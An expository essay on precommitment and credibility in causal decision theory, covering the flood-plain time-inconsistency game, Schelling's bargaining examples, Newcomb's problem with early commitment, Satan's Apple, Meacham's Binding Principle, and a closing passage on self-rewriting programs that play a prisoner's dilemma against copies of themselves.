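# Precommitment for causal decision theorists, and how the credibility of commitments affects it

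## Causal decision theory, commitment and credibility

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to puzzles in which an act is a sign of a good outcome but does not cause it. Precommitment is a step an agent takes now that fixes what it will do later, or makes the alternatives worse for it. Examples are signing a contract with a penalty clause and handing a decision to someone with rigid instructions. People respond to what they expect an agent to do, so if precommitting changes their expectations, it can affect how they act, and those effects matter under CDT. Economists came to the same questions through work on bargaining and public policy.

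### The formula

Suppose an agent is considering an act A, and let S₁, S₂ and so on be the ways the rest of the world might be, exactly one of which obtains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces one standard version of the theory to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote in 1972 and that Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed in 1978. In that version the expected utility of A is

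EU(A) = Σᵢ P(A > Sᵢ) · U(A & Sᵢ)

Here U(A & Sᵢ) measures how good the agent considers doing A in state Sᵢ to be. The conditional A > Sᵢ means "if the agent were to do A, Sᵢ would obtain", and P(A > Sᵢ) is the agent's degree of belief in it. Σᵢ denotes the sum of the products over all states. The agent should pick an act whose total is at least as high as that of any other.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) replaces P(A > Sᵢ) with the ordinary conditional probability P(Sᵢ | A), so it counts what an act is evidence for as well as what it causes. The two probabilities differ, for example, when two isolated people who think exactly alike each decide whether to cooperate. One person's cooperation is excellent evidence that the other cooperates too, but has no effect on the other. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*,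 express the contrast in the notation of causal models. EDT evaluates the expected utility given D = d, where D is the decision and d the act, while CDT evaluates the expected utility given do(D = d), where "do" means setting the decision from outside, independently of whatever normally produces it.

For commitment, timing matters most in the formula. If a state is already settled when the agent acts, P(A > Sᵢ) equals P(Sᵢ) for every act A. An agent who follows CDT therefore considers how an act will influence what other people do afterwards, but ignores how well they would have treated the agent earlier if they had expected a different act.

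### Choosing afresh

That neglect of the past can be expensive. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, describe a flood plain on which the government would rather nobody built. Once houses stand there, however, the government prefers paying for dams and levees to letting the houses flood. Some illustrative payoffs make the structure easier to follow:

| What happens | Households get | Government gets |
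|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 0 | 0 |
| Houses go up, and the government builds levees | 2 | −4 |
| Houses go up, and the government builds no levees | −5 | −10 |

We can solve such a game by reasoning backwards from the last choice. If houses are standing, the government compares −4 with −10 and builds the levees. The households can work this out, so they compare 2 with 0 and build, which leaves the government with −4. Now suppose a law makes it impossible for the government to build levees there. Households then compare −5 with 0 and stay away, and the government gets 0. Losing an option it would certainly have used makes the government four units better off.

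Kydland and Prescott prove the point more generally for two periods. Let S be the value that the policymaker wants to maximise, π₂ the policy of the second period, x₁ and x₂ the decisions that people make in the first and second periods, and X₁ and X₂ the functions that give those decisions. The best second-period policy satisfies

(∂S/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁) = 0

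A policymaker who chooses afresh in the second period sets only the first bracket to zero, because x₁ is already fixed and the remaining term, which measures how the expectation of π₂ shaped x₁, seems irrelevant. The two policies coincide only if that term is zero, either because people in the first period do not respond to the later policy or because their response does not affect S.

This problem arises because nothing induces the later policymaker to count an effect that runs through earlier expectations. It is not due to short-sightedness, since Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymaker in their model takes the whole future into account at every step. The households don't need perfect foresight either, only some idea of how the government will react. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls such predicaments "dynamic choice problems", in which a series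 of choices serves someone badly even though each choice seems well suited to that person's concerns.

### Four things that go by the name of commitment

The government could try to escape this problem by declaring that it will never build levees. But as the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out about this case, policymakers can rule out disaster relief today and provide it tomorrow. The announcement doesn't change the choice the government will face later. Collins's *Strategic moves and commitment* gives a numerical example in which a customer threatens to complain if a company provides bad service. After bad service, the customer gets −1 from complaining and 1 from keeping quiet, so the customer will keep quiet. The company gets 2 from bad service and 1 from good, so it provides bad service whether or not it has heard the threat.

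Intending is different from announcing, since one can intend something in silence and announce something one does not intend. But an intention does not by itself alter the payoffs either. When the moment comes, an agent who follows CDT compares the available acts again, and what it meant to do last week is not among their effects. (Whether such an agent can so much as form an intention that it foresees abandoning is a puzzle of its own.)

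Penalizing deviation does change the last choice. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the classic example. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away, whereas without the bet it would have left him $3,000 better off. A seller who sees this can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The size of the penalty matters. If the forfeit were only $3,000, the buyer would still gain by paying any price below $17,000, and a seller who knew this would hold out for more than $16,000.

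The last method is to remove the option altogether. Schelling's buyer might instead be an agent whose board has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, so he can no longer choose to pay $17,000. Only this method is binding in the sense of full precommitment, which means the later choice is no longer open. A penalty is a partial precommitment, and an announcement or intention alone is not a precommitment.

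In practice, the line between a penalty and a lost option is blurry. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, describes precommitment devices as making defection impossible or extremely costly, and for an agent who follows CDT, a large enough penalty prevents defection just as effectively as removing the option. But a penalty can sometimes be negotiated away. Schelling points out that the seller may offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The bet then only shifts the haggling to the seller and the third party. Spreading the bet over many people helps, because buying them all off may cost too much.

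### Binding as an extra option and binding as willpower

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) distinguishes two accounts of what it is for an agent to be able to bind itself. On the first, the agent has extra acts available. If its future is represented as a branching tree of choices, each branching point has one further act for every complete strategy the agent might follow, and that act leads directly to the outcome that following the strategy would have produced. On the second, the tree is unchanged and the agent has extra willpower: it can plan a course and then invariably carry it through.

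A case that Meacham takes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne shows what the extra acts can do. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many she is expelled from Eden, which lowers her total by 10. Accepting any given piece leaves her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them all and finishes with 1 − 10 = −9. If she also had an act that bound her to take the first hundred pieces and refuse the rest, she could finish with nearly 1. Nobody in this case is responding to expectations about Eve, so the value of binding does not always come from its influence on others, though it does in games like the flood plain.

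Willpower gives no such advantage to an agent who always follows CDT, as Meacham argues. If the plan prescribes what CDT would prescribe at every step, the agent ends up with the same outcome it would have reached without willpower. If the plan departs from CDT at some step, the agent cannot carry it out, because by hypothesis it always follows CDT. The extra act avoids this problem because the agent evaluates it at the start, while its effects are still to come, and afterwards faces no further choice at which CDT could prescribe something else.

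One might object that an iron will should count as an extra option. If an agent can decide this morning to become one that will refuse to build levees whatever happens, then making that change looks like an act with consequences, and CDT can recommend it. Meacham allows resolve to be modelled this way and notes that doing so turns willpower into binding of the first sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on CDT similarly concedes that CDT may approve of cultivating a disposition in advance while condemning the act it later prompts. The agent who then performs the act is either no longer free to do otherwise or no longer following CDT.

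The serious rival to this approach is the view that a rational agent can be resolute, meaning that it sticks to a plan even when the plan conflicts with its present preferences. Andreou surveys the arguments for this view. If they succeed, only irrationally irresolute people need to pay for a precommitment device, because firm resolution achieves the same thing without one. But a resolute agent does not always choose the act with the best causal consequences at each moment, so the view is an alternative to CDT and does not help agents who follow CDT.

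The value of commitment to a CDT agent does not settle whether CDT is true. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defend standard decision theory roughly on the grounds that its adherents do badly only when they cannot bind themselves. Meacham disagrees, and seems right to argue that adding binding acts creates a different problem, and that doing well in it does not excuse doing badly in the original. Some other decision rules also avoid the bad outcomes when binding is unavailable, including one that tells an agent to do what it would originally have wanted to bind itself to do.

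### Reliability, credibility and observability

Suppose the government does pass a law against levees. Three easily confused quantities then matter. Reliability is the probability that the government will keep its commitment. Credibility is the probability that others assign to its doing so. Observability is how accurately others can see whether the government has committed itself, and to what.

Whether the households build depends on how credible they find the law. If they assign probability p to the law surviving once houses are built, building is worth −5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − 7p, to them, so they stay away once p exceeds 2/7, about 29%. If they put p at 20%, they build even if the government is certain to keep the law, and if they put it at 30%, they stay away even if the government would not keep it. Schelling imagines a society in which "cross my heart" is absolutely binding, and adds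 that it may be enough for people to believe that it is. He also remarks that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

Observability can fail even when the other two conditions hold. Schelling describes two bargainers who negotiate by letter. Each commitment takes effect when it is signed, but the other party learns of it only when the letter is delivered. Everyone keeps such commitments, and everyone knows this. Both bargainers may still sign incompatible demands before either letter arrives, in which case there is no sale. Schelling calls a commitment that nobody can see a "needless surrender of flexibility".

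A commitment can be public even when nobody can tell whether it has been kept. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, declared that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. But it had not set the base figures, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, and Schelling reports that this allotment plan "suffered from implausibility". If nobody can detect a breach, neither a penalty nor a damaged reputation can deter it.

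### When to commit

A commitment channel is any means of making a precommitment and showing it to others: a contract, a deposit, a published instruction. Let q₁ be the probability that others respond favourably if the agent uses the channel, and q₀ the probability that they do so if it does not. Let V be how much better the favourable response is for the agent than the unfavourable one, c the price of the channel, and k the expected cost of having to keep the commitment, that is, of acting as promised when something else would by then be better. The agent should commit if

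(q₁ − q₀) · V > c + k

This argument uses only CDT. Committing and not committing are two acts. Measured relative to the unfavourable response, committing has expected utility q₁V − c − k and not committing has q₀V, so the inequality holds when committing has the higher expected utility. The probabilities must be causal, so that q₁ − q₀ is the amount by which committing would raise the chance of a good response. A correlation between committing and good responses is not enough.

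In the flood plain example, suppose that passing the law costs 0.5, that households will certainly build without it, and that if it passes there is a 90% chance that they hear of it and believe it enough to stay away. Keeping them away is worth 4, so the expected benefit is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. If they build anyway, the government must let the houses flood and loses 6 more than if it had built levees, so the expected cost of keeping the commitment is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The total expected cost is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, which is less than 3.6, so the government should pass the law. If the chance that households stay away is only 40%, the benefit falls to 1.6 and the cost rises to 0.5 + 3.6 = 4.1, so the government does better not to pass it. The benefit equals the cost when the chance is 65%.

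Reliability adds to the benefit of a commitment only through credibility, but it also raises the expected loss, because a government that might give in would sometimes escape the loss of 6. In the 40% case, if the government would keep the law only one time in five once houses stood, and could break it without penalty, the expected loss from the law would fall from 3.6 to 0.72 and passing it would become worthwhile. With credibility held fixed, then, the committing party would often prefer to be less reliable than it looks. The households have good reason to suspect this, so credibility is hard to establish without a channel that others can inspect.

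The term k also covers occasions that nobody foresaw. The St. Louis Fed concedes to defenders of discretion that a strict rule against bailouts would leave the victims without help if a river that hardly ever floods did flood. The loss from keeping a commitment comes after a favourable response if the commitment is a promise, and after an unfavourable one if it is a threat.

The left side of the inequality is zero whenever the others have already acted. If the households started building last year, a law passed today cannot change their decision to build, so q₁ equals q₀. The same holds if they have not built but acted long ago on a forecast of what the government would do. Meacham's example is a predictor who makes her forecast before the agent is born. No commitment the agent makes can influence that forecast, so CDT gives the agent no reason to pay anything to commit.

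## Newcomb's problem with a chance to commit before the prediction

Whether a commitment can influence a predictor depends on when she makes her forecast. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice, and she put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to one-box. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give her a record of being right 99% of the time, so about 99% of one-boxers find the million, compared with about 1% of two-boxers. Dollars will stand for utility throughout.

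CDT recommends taking both boxes. Let x be the agent's degree of belief that the opaque box is full. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents, so CDT uses the same x for both acts. One-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000x and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000x + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever x is. EDT instead uses the probability that the box is full given each act. This gives one-boxing an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing.

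Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, defends the causal verdict with a scaled-down version in which one box always holds $10 more than the other. The player chooses for an orphan, Oliver, who can see inside both boxes. Oliver begs the player to take the box with more money, and he would do so whatever he saw. A player who follows EDT refuses, and would even give up $60 of Oliver's money to stop him from describing the contents. After hearing the description, the player would take the box with more money, and taking it is a sign that both boxes hold little.

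### Committing before the prediction

Suppose the agent learns about the boxes a day before the predictor studies it, and can bind itself to take only the opaque one. Committing would then help cause the prediction. A bound agent can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. An agent that does not commit will take both boxes later, and knows that it will. The predictor will foresee this 99% of the time, so the agent can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. A causal decision theorist would therefore pay up to $979,000 to commit.

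CDT assigns committing and not committing the same two values that EDT assigned to one-boxing and two-boxing, but only while the agent can still affect the prediction. In the inequality (q₁ − q₀) · V > c + k, the chances of a full box with and without the commitment are q₁ = 0.99 and q₀ = 0.01, and V is $1,000,000. The cost k of keeping the commitment is $1,000, because a committed agent always gives up the transparent box. Committing is therefore worthwhile if its cost c is less than $980,000 − $1,000 = $979,000.

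The predictor doesn't have to be nearly this good. If she is right with probability r about both kinds of agent, a free commitment is worthwhile when

r · 1,000,000 > (1 − r) · 1,000,000 + 1,000

Adding 1,000,000r to both sides gives 2,000,000r > 1,001,000, so the forecaster's accuracy r must exceed the break-even point of 50.05%.

The agent needs even less than this, because accuracy matters only to the extent that the forecast responds to the commitment. Suppose a suspicious predictor fills the box for 1% of agents who have bound themselves to one box and for 0.5% of those who have not. She is wrong about almost every bound agent. But committing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, and not committing is worth $5,000 + $1,000 = $6,000, so the agent should still commit if the price is below $4,000. In general, even a free commitment is worth making only if it raises the chance of a full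 box by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

### Devices that sometimes fail

Suppose the agent's commitment device holds only with probability h. The agent takes one box if it holds, and otherwise chooses freely and takes both. The device's value depends on what the predictor is trying to predict.

She might forecast the actual act, which means she can also tell, with 99% accuracy, whether the device will hold. The agent then expects

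h · 990,000 + (1 − h) · 11,000 = 11,000 + 979,000h

A device that holds half the time raises the agent's expected payoff from $11,000 to $500,500, so it is worth up to $489,500. The expected payoff would be the same with a perfect predictor, because when the two acts are equally likely, the predictor's mistakes give the agent the million after two-boxing as often as they withhold it after one-boxing.

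Alternatively, the predictor might see only how reliable the device is, and fill the box only if she is at least 90% sure that the agent will take one box. If the device holds only half the time, she leaves the box empty. The agent then gets nothing if the device holds and $1,000 if it fails, an average of $500. Without the device it would have got $1,000 for certain, so even a free device leaves it $500 worse off on average.

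| Chance that the device holds | Agent's expected value if she forecasts the act (99% accurate) | Agent's expected value if she must be 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $11,000 | $1,000 |
| 50% | $500,500 | $500 |
| 89% | $882,310 | $110 |
| 90% | $892,100 | $1,000,100 |
| 100% | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |

With the first predictor, any increase in the device's reliability raises the agent's expected payoff. With the second, the best device is the least reliable one that still convinces her, because the agent gains if the device fails after she has filled the box. Each percentage point of reliability above 90% costs the agent $10 on average, but a device just short of 90% costs it about $1 million. An agent unsure how she will rate its device therefore has good reason to buy more reliability than it needs.

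### A bound agent no longer decides

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent two binding commitments. The first is to take only one box, and it takes effect before the prediction. The second is not to smoke in the "smoking lesion" problem, an invented case in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the agent, who enjoys smoking, to eagerly accept the first commitment and reject the second, since committing not to smoke would not remove a lesion. They cite Burgess, whose proposed resolution of Newcomb's problem in 2004 divides the problem into two stages.

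The first stage ends when the predictor has obtained the information she will use, even if she makes and announces her forecast later. During this stage the agent can influence whether the million goes into the box, so it should commit itself to one-boxing. In the second stage it no longer can, and it should take both boxes. For example, if the predictor scans the agent's brain on Monday and works out her forecast from the scan on Tuesday, a commitment made on Monday night comes too late.

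Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, explains why this advice is coherent even though it seems to tell the same agent both to one-box and to two-box. On his account, binding turns the agent's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan, taking one box without deciding to. A rational agent can therefore end up one-boxing even though, in Schwarz's view, nobody can rationally decide to one-box. This description also fits the devices that sometimes fail, because when one fails, the agent again has a decision to make and takes both boxes.

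All this assumes that the agent expects to face the problem. Schwarz considers a suggestion he attributes to Wolfgang Spohn, that we should bind ourselves to one-boxing now in case we ever meet such a predictor. He replies with a case called Newcomb's Revenge, in which the boxes look the same, but a demon has tried to detect what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's problem and has put the million in the opaque box only if the agent would two-box there. Everyone facing the demon takes both boxes. Those disposed to one-box in the original problem get $1,000, and those disposed to two-box get $1,001,000.

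If the demon is also 99% accurate, a disposition to one-box gains $979,000 on average when the agent meets the predictor and loses $980,000 when it meets the demon. Binding in advance is worthwhile only if the agent is more likely to meet the predictor than the demon. A reader of Schwarz's post objects that people often trust those they judge trustworthy, whereas vengeful demons are rare. That seems right, and it would often justify acquiring a reputation for honesty. But the case for binding then depends on what the agent believes about its surroundings, as the case for any other action does under CDT.

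### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Most criticism of CDT concerns agents who had no chance to bind themselves. Critics ask why, if two-boxing is rational, one-boxers nearly always leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, considers two ways of turning the taunt into an argument. The first is that rational people maximise expected return, and with a 90% reliable predictor the expected return is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. This assumes what CDT denies, because "expected return" here means expected value as EDT calculates it. The second, which Wells thinks is better, is that people who follow EDT get richer in Newcomb's problem, and the best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice there and CDT doesn't.

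Gibbard and Harper answered that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards irrationality, irrational people will get rich. David Lewis, another early defender of CDT, wrote that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Wells illustrates this with a case he calls Bluecomb, in which an observer puts a million in the opaque box if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. Suppose that blue-eyed agents usually one-box and green-eyed agents two-box. The blue-eyed one-boxers get rich because the observer put a million in their opaque boxes, and each of them wasted $1,000 by leaving the other box. Similarly, if Newcomb's predictor works from a brain scan, one-boxers get rich because they tend to have the neural property that she rewards.

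Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, points out that the predictor does not punish rationality, because she cares only about the agent's choice. A CDT agent who would feel terrible about taking the thousand might rationally leave it behind, and the predictor would fill the box for that agent too. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem unfair if it directly rewards or punishes agents for their decision procedures, as when a predictor favours agents who always pick the alphabetically first act. They deny that Newcomb's problem is unfair in this way, because an agent only has to predictably take one box to get the million.

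Greene is right about what the predictor rewards, but I don't think this rescues the critics' argument. The causal reply requires that one-boxers and two-boxers face different boxes and that their present choice did not cause the difference. Both remain true if the predictor ignores people's reasons. The chance to commit early doesn't help the critics either. A green-eyed agent who knew about Bluecomb the day before would gladly pay for blue contact lenses, and nobody would conclude that having blue eyes is rational. Similarly, a willingness to pay $979,000 to become a predictable one-boxer shows that being one is valuable before the forecast, but not that leaving the $1,000 behind is sensible afterwards.

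### Satan's Apple and the defence from binding

CDT agents also do badly in some cases where their rivals had no better opportunities. In Satan's Apple, Eve takes every piece of the apple and is expelled from Eden, though a less rational Eve offered the same pieces could have stopped in time.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) distinguishes two versions of the case. In one, Eve must decide all at once which pieces to take. Satan argues that because taking each piece is better than refusing it, rationality requires her to take them all. That inference works when there are finitely many options, because then some complete selection is best, and it must include every piece that is better taken than refused. With infinitely many pieces, there is no best selection, and Eve should take some large finite number.

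In the other version, Satan offers the pieces one after another. If Eve can bind herself at the start, she can choose a whole plan, as in the first version. If she can't, what she should do depends on whether she thinks her present choice will influence her later ones. If she is confident that refusing piece 1 would make her refuse the rest, and that taking it would make her take them all, she should refuse it. But if she is sure her choice has no such influence, CDT requires her to take every piece, and Arntzenius and colleagues accept this conclusion. To make it easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece. Adviser 37 wants only the best for Eve and cannot affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37. The other advisers should reason the same way, and if they do, Eve takes every piece and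 loses her place in the Garden.

They argue that no single choice in the sequence is a mistake, and that a sequence of rational choices cannot be irrational, because people only ever face one decision at a time. They conclude that the ability to bind oneself is extremely useful and that lacking it is no failure of rationality. Rational agents who lack it are exploited in situations like Satan's offer. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* adds that such agents are open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss, even though their preferences show no obvious defect.

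Arntzenius and colleagues concede, in a note crediting Jamie Dreier, that the binding has to be very robust. Suppose that, despite her device, Eve has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each piece. Over infinitely many pieces, she is certain to take infinitely many and so lose Eden. The device is therefore worth nothing to her, although in Newcomb's problem even one that failed half the time could be worth nearly half a million dollars.

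### The Binding Principle

Meacham generalises this defence into what he calls the Binding Principle: if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory. He sets aside rules contrived to exploit the principle, such as maximising expected utility if you can bind yourself and minimising it if you can't. He then works out what else the principle would imply, and the results are awkward for its defenders.

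Causalists have two answers to "why ain'cha rich?" besides the one about rewarding irrationality. One, from Gibbard and Harper, uses a version of the problem in which both boxes are transparent. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, because the agent can already see whether the million is there. Followers of either theory usually leave with $1,000, while an agent who took one box whatever it saw would usually leave with a million. If being rich proved that an agent was rational, this one-boxer would be rational, which supporters of EDT don't believe.

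*No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) gives the other answer, which is to dismiss the objection. Its example, as Meacham recounts it, is a series of ten baseball games, in each of which the Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win its bet. A CDT agent ignores her, since the news doesn't affect the game, and backs the Yankees for an expected profit of $7 over the series. An EDT agent reasons that if it is going to win, it would rather win $2, and if it is going to lose, it would rather lose $1, so it backs the Red Sox every time and expects to lose $7.

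Neither answer works if the Binding Principle is true. An EDT agent that could bind itself would do so before seeing into the boxes or hearing from the predictor, and would do well in both cases, so the losses of EDT agents that can't bind themselves would not count against EDT. But when the predictor made her forecast before any chance to commit, a CDT agent that can bind itself still takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The principle was supposed to protect standard decision theory, but it leaves CDT as the only one of the two theories with a loss to explain.

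In other cases the Binding Principle helps CDT. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo and waits for him there. As soon as the man leans towards one city, he has evidence that Death is in it, and CDT then favours the other. In Reed Richter's version, the man starts halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from either, five hours before nightfall, when jackals will eat anyone still in the desert. If he follows CDT, he walks one way until he begins to expect Death there, then turns round, and keeps doing this for four hours, when he has to head for the nearer city to escape the jackals. If he could bind himself to keep walking, he would choose a city and go, so by the Binding Principle his dithering is no objection to CDT.

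Meacham rejects the principle by comparing it with an older defence of CDT. Some causalists pointed out that instability tends to disappear if the man can perform a "mixed act", such as letting a coin decide where he goes. Meacham finds it implausible that this excuses a theory's bad results when they arise only for agents who can't perform mixed acts. If Death cannot predict how the coin lands, adding it turns near-certain death into a 50% chance of survival. That is a different predicament, so CDT's success in it is no evidence of how well CDT handles the original. Omniscience would be desirable too, but a theory's bad advice to people who lack it still counts against the theory. He thinks that adding binding acts also replaces the original problem with a different one.

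He does accept the weaker claim that if every decision rule led unbound agents to disaster in some case, the disaster would not count against any particular rule. But some rules avoid it, including his "cohesive" theory, on which an agent acts as it would originally have wanted to bind itself to act. That theory has drawbacks. It implies that an alcoholic should go to a bar for the atmosphere, even if she is fairly sure that she will drink, because the best plan is to go and not drink. One version also implies that an agent should take only one box when both are transparent.

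Greene objects to the binding defence with a different comparison. A CDT agent who could charm the predictor into handing over the million anyway would do as well as anyone, but we wouldn't say ordinary CDT agents lose because they lack charm. Even if an ability would have prevented a loss, the agent is not necessarily being punished for lacking it.

Schwarz is less persuaded by the comparison with mixed acts, since he has argued elsewhere that ideally rational agents need to be able to randomise. He is also somewhat sympathetic to the idea that they need to be able to bind themselves, which he attributes to Arntzenius and colleagues, although their draft denies that lacking this ability is a defect of rationality. Meacham's analogy is no objection for someone who accepts both requirements. But these are requirements on ideal agents, and they don't settle what an agent without a device should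 do. On that question, Meacham and Greene seem to me to have the stronger case. The Binding Principle is too strong, and CDT's defence in Newcomb's problem has to rest on the point about unequal opportunities, which doesn't involve binding.

### Should a theory recommend itself?

Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision rule for a series of problems is itself a decision problem, and that a rule might recommend adopting another rule that conflicts with it. Meacham makes this precise using strategies, each of which specifies an act for every decision problem the agent might face. A rule recommends itself, relative to given beliefs and values, if the strategies its followers carry out are among those the rule ranks highest.

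No rule should have to pass this test in every situation. An agent may expect to forget something important, start to care about different things, or lapse from the rule, as the alcoholic does, and its rule may then favor a strategy that the agent won't carry out. Meacham sets these cases aside and finds that EDT and CDT still fail. EDT ranks taking one box above what its followers do when both boxes are transparent, and CDT ranks stopping after a hundred pieces above what Eve does if she follows it. CDT also fails in Newcomb's problem when it evaluates strategies before the prediction, because it values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing, which its followers carry out, at $11,000.

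If the agent can bind itself, the failures disappear, because both theories then recommend binding. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an advantage of functional decision theory, their alternative to both, that its followers don't need binding commitments. They also think that a CDT agent's different responses to an offer to commit to one-boxing and an offer to commit to giving up smoking show a difference between predictors and lesions, which CDT doesn't account for in the choice itself.

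Burgess's two stages suggest an answer. CDT already explains why the agent treats the offers differently, because a commitment made early enough affects the forecast, while no commitment affects the lesion. After the forecast, the agent's choice has no effect on either, so CDT treats them alike. The agent can also judge on Monday that it would be good to become a one-boxer and on Wednesday that it would be good to take both boxes without contradiction, since the two judgments concern different acts with different effects. The charge of self-defeat would be justified if CDT ranked the same acts in two ways at the same moment, but CDT gives them only one ranking at a time.

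That answer defends CDT's consistency, but needing a device is still a disadvantage. In a world with such predictors, a rule whose followers would pay up to $979,000 for protection against their own later choices is worse to have than one whose followers need no protection. Critics who think a theory of rationality should be good to have will count this against CDT, while those who think it should identify the best available act will not. Newcomb's Revenge gives the second group some support, because it shows that which dispositions are good to have depends on which predictors happen to exist.

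### A tragedy of the commons within one person

Gallow gives a case in which a CDT agent without a commitment device loses money even though nobody has rigged the opportunities. There are three boxes, A, B and C, and a predictor who is 80% reliable has forecast which one the agent will end up with. If she forecast A, she put $100 in B and a bill for $100 in C. If she forecast B, the money is in C and the bill is in A. If she forecast C, the money is in A and the bill is in B. The agent tells an assistant to fetch A. The assistant then removes C as an option and offers to fetch B instead of A for $60.

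Let a be the agent's probability that it will end up with A. With only A and B available, the expected utility of A is 70a − 70 and that of B is 70a. B is therefore worth $70 more to a CDT agent, whatever it expects to do, so it pays the $60. If it had begun with B, the assistant would have offered C on the same terms, and if it had begun with C, he would have offered A. The box it ends up with is worth $0 on average, so it loses an average of $60 each time it plays. An agent that was indifferent between any two of the boxes would refuse to pay and would break even on average.

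Gallow accepts that CDT has this consequence and compares it to a tragedy of the commons, in which each herder sensibly grazes one more animal and together they ruin the pasture. An agent who can't bind its future selves is like a group that can't coordinate, because each stage of the agent chooses well given what it controls, but the stages together do badly.

*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* defends the same treatment of later choices against Arif Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance case. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The agent will bet that she was right, because she nearly always is. A CDT agent who is confident that the predictor forecast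 one-boxing will therefore one-box and then bet that she was right, for $125 if she did forecast it and −$75 if she didn't. Two-boxing and betting that the predictor was wrong would have paid $50 more in either case, but the agent never controls both choices at once. Similarly, two prisoners who inform on each other could have done better together, but neither could have brought about the better outcome alone.

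Whether someone's future choices really are like another person's is open to dispute. Some philosophers hold that having made a plan gives a rational agent reason to stick to it, and as Gallow notes, supporters of both CDT and EDT can take this view. On the view he defends, the remedy is a device that lets the agent bind itself to a box at the outset. Whichever box it could name first, it could instead bind itself to the one it would otherwise switch to, and receive the same contents without the fee. CDT would have it pay anything less than $60 for this device.

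## Blackmail based on a copy made before the chance to commit

A causal decision theorist will give up a lot to make a commitment that can still affect a prediction, but nothing to make one that comes too late to affect it. This is a problem for computer programs, because anyone who has kept an old copy of a program can study it to work out how the program will behave today, including whether it will have committed itself in the meantime.

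### Before and after the copying

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a program that follows CDT, can rewrite its own code, and will soon play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. If both players cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player cares only about its own payoff. Events happen in this order:

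1. The program may rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. Each copy may rewrite itself.
4. The copies play, without communicating.

At time 1, the program can rewrite itself so that it will cooperate. The copy will inherit the new code, so both players will cooperate and each get 2. If the program doesn't rewrite itself, both players will follow CDT, defect and each get 1. Rewriting itself is therefore the right choice under CDT.

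If it misses that chance, each copy can still make exactly the same change at time 3, but under CDT it is now better not to. Let p be the probability that the other player will cooperate. A copy's choice can no longer affect p, so cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Binding itself to cooperate would therefore lower a copy's expected payoff by 1, whatever p is. Both copies decline to bind themselves, both defect, and each gets 1.

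The program has the same preferences at times 1 and 3, but its choice can affect the other player's code only at time 1. Soares and Fallenstein call an agent's preferences, together with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently, its "optimization target". In their terms, CDT's target drifts, and a CDT agent pays for early commitments to stop the drift.

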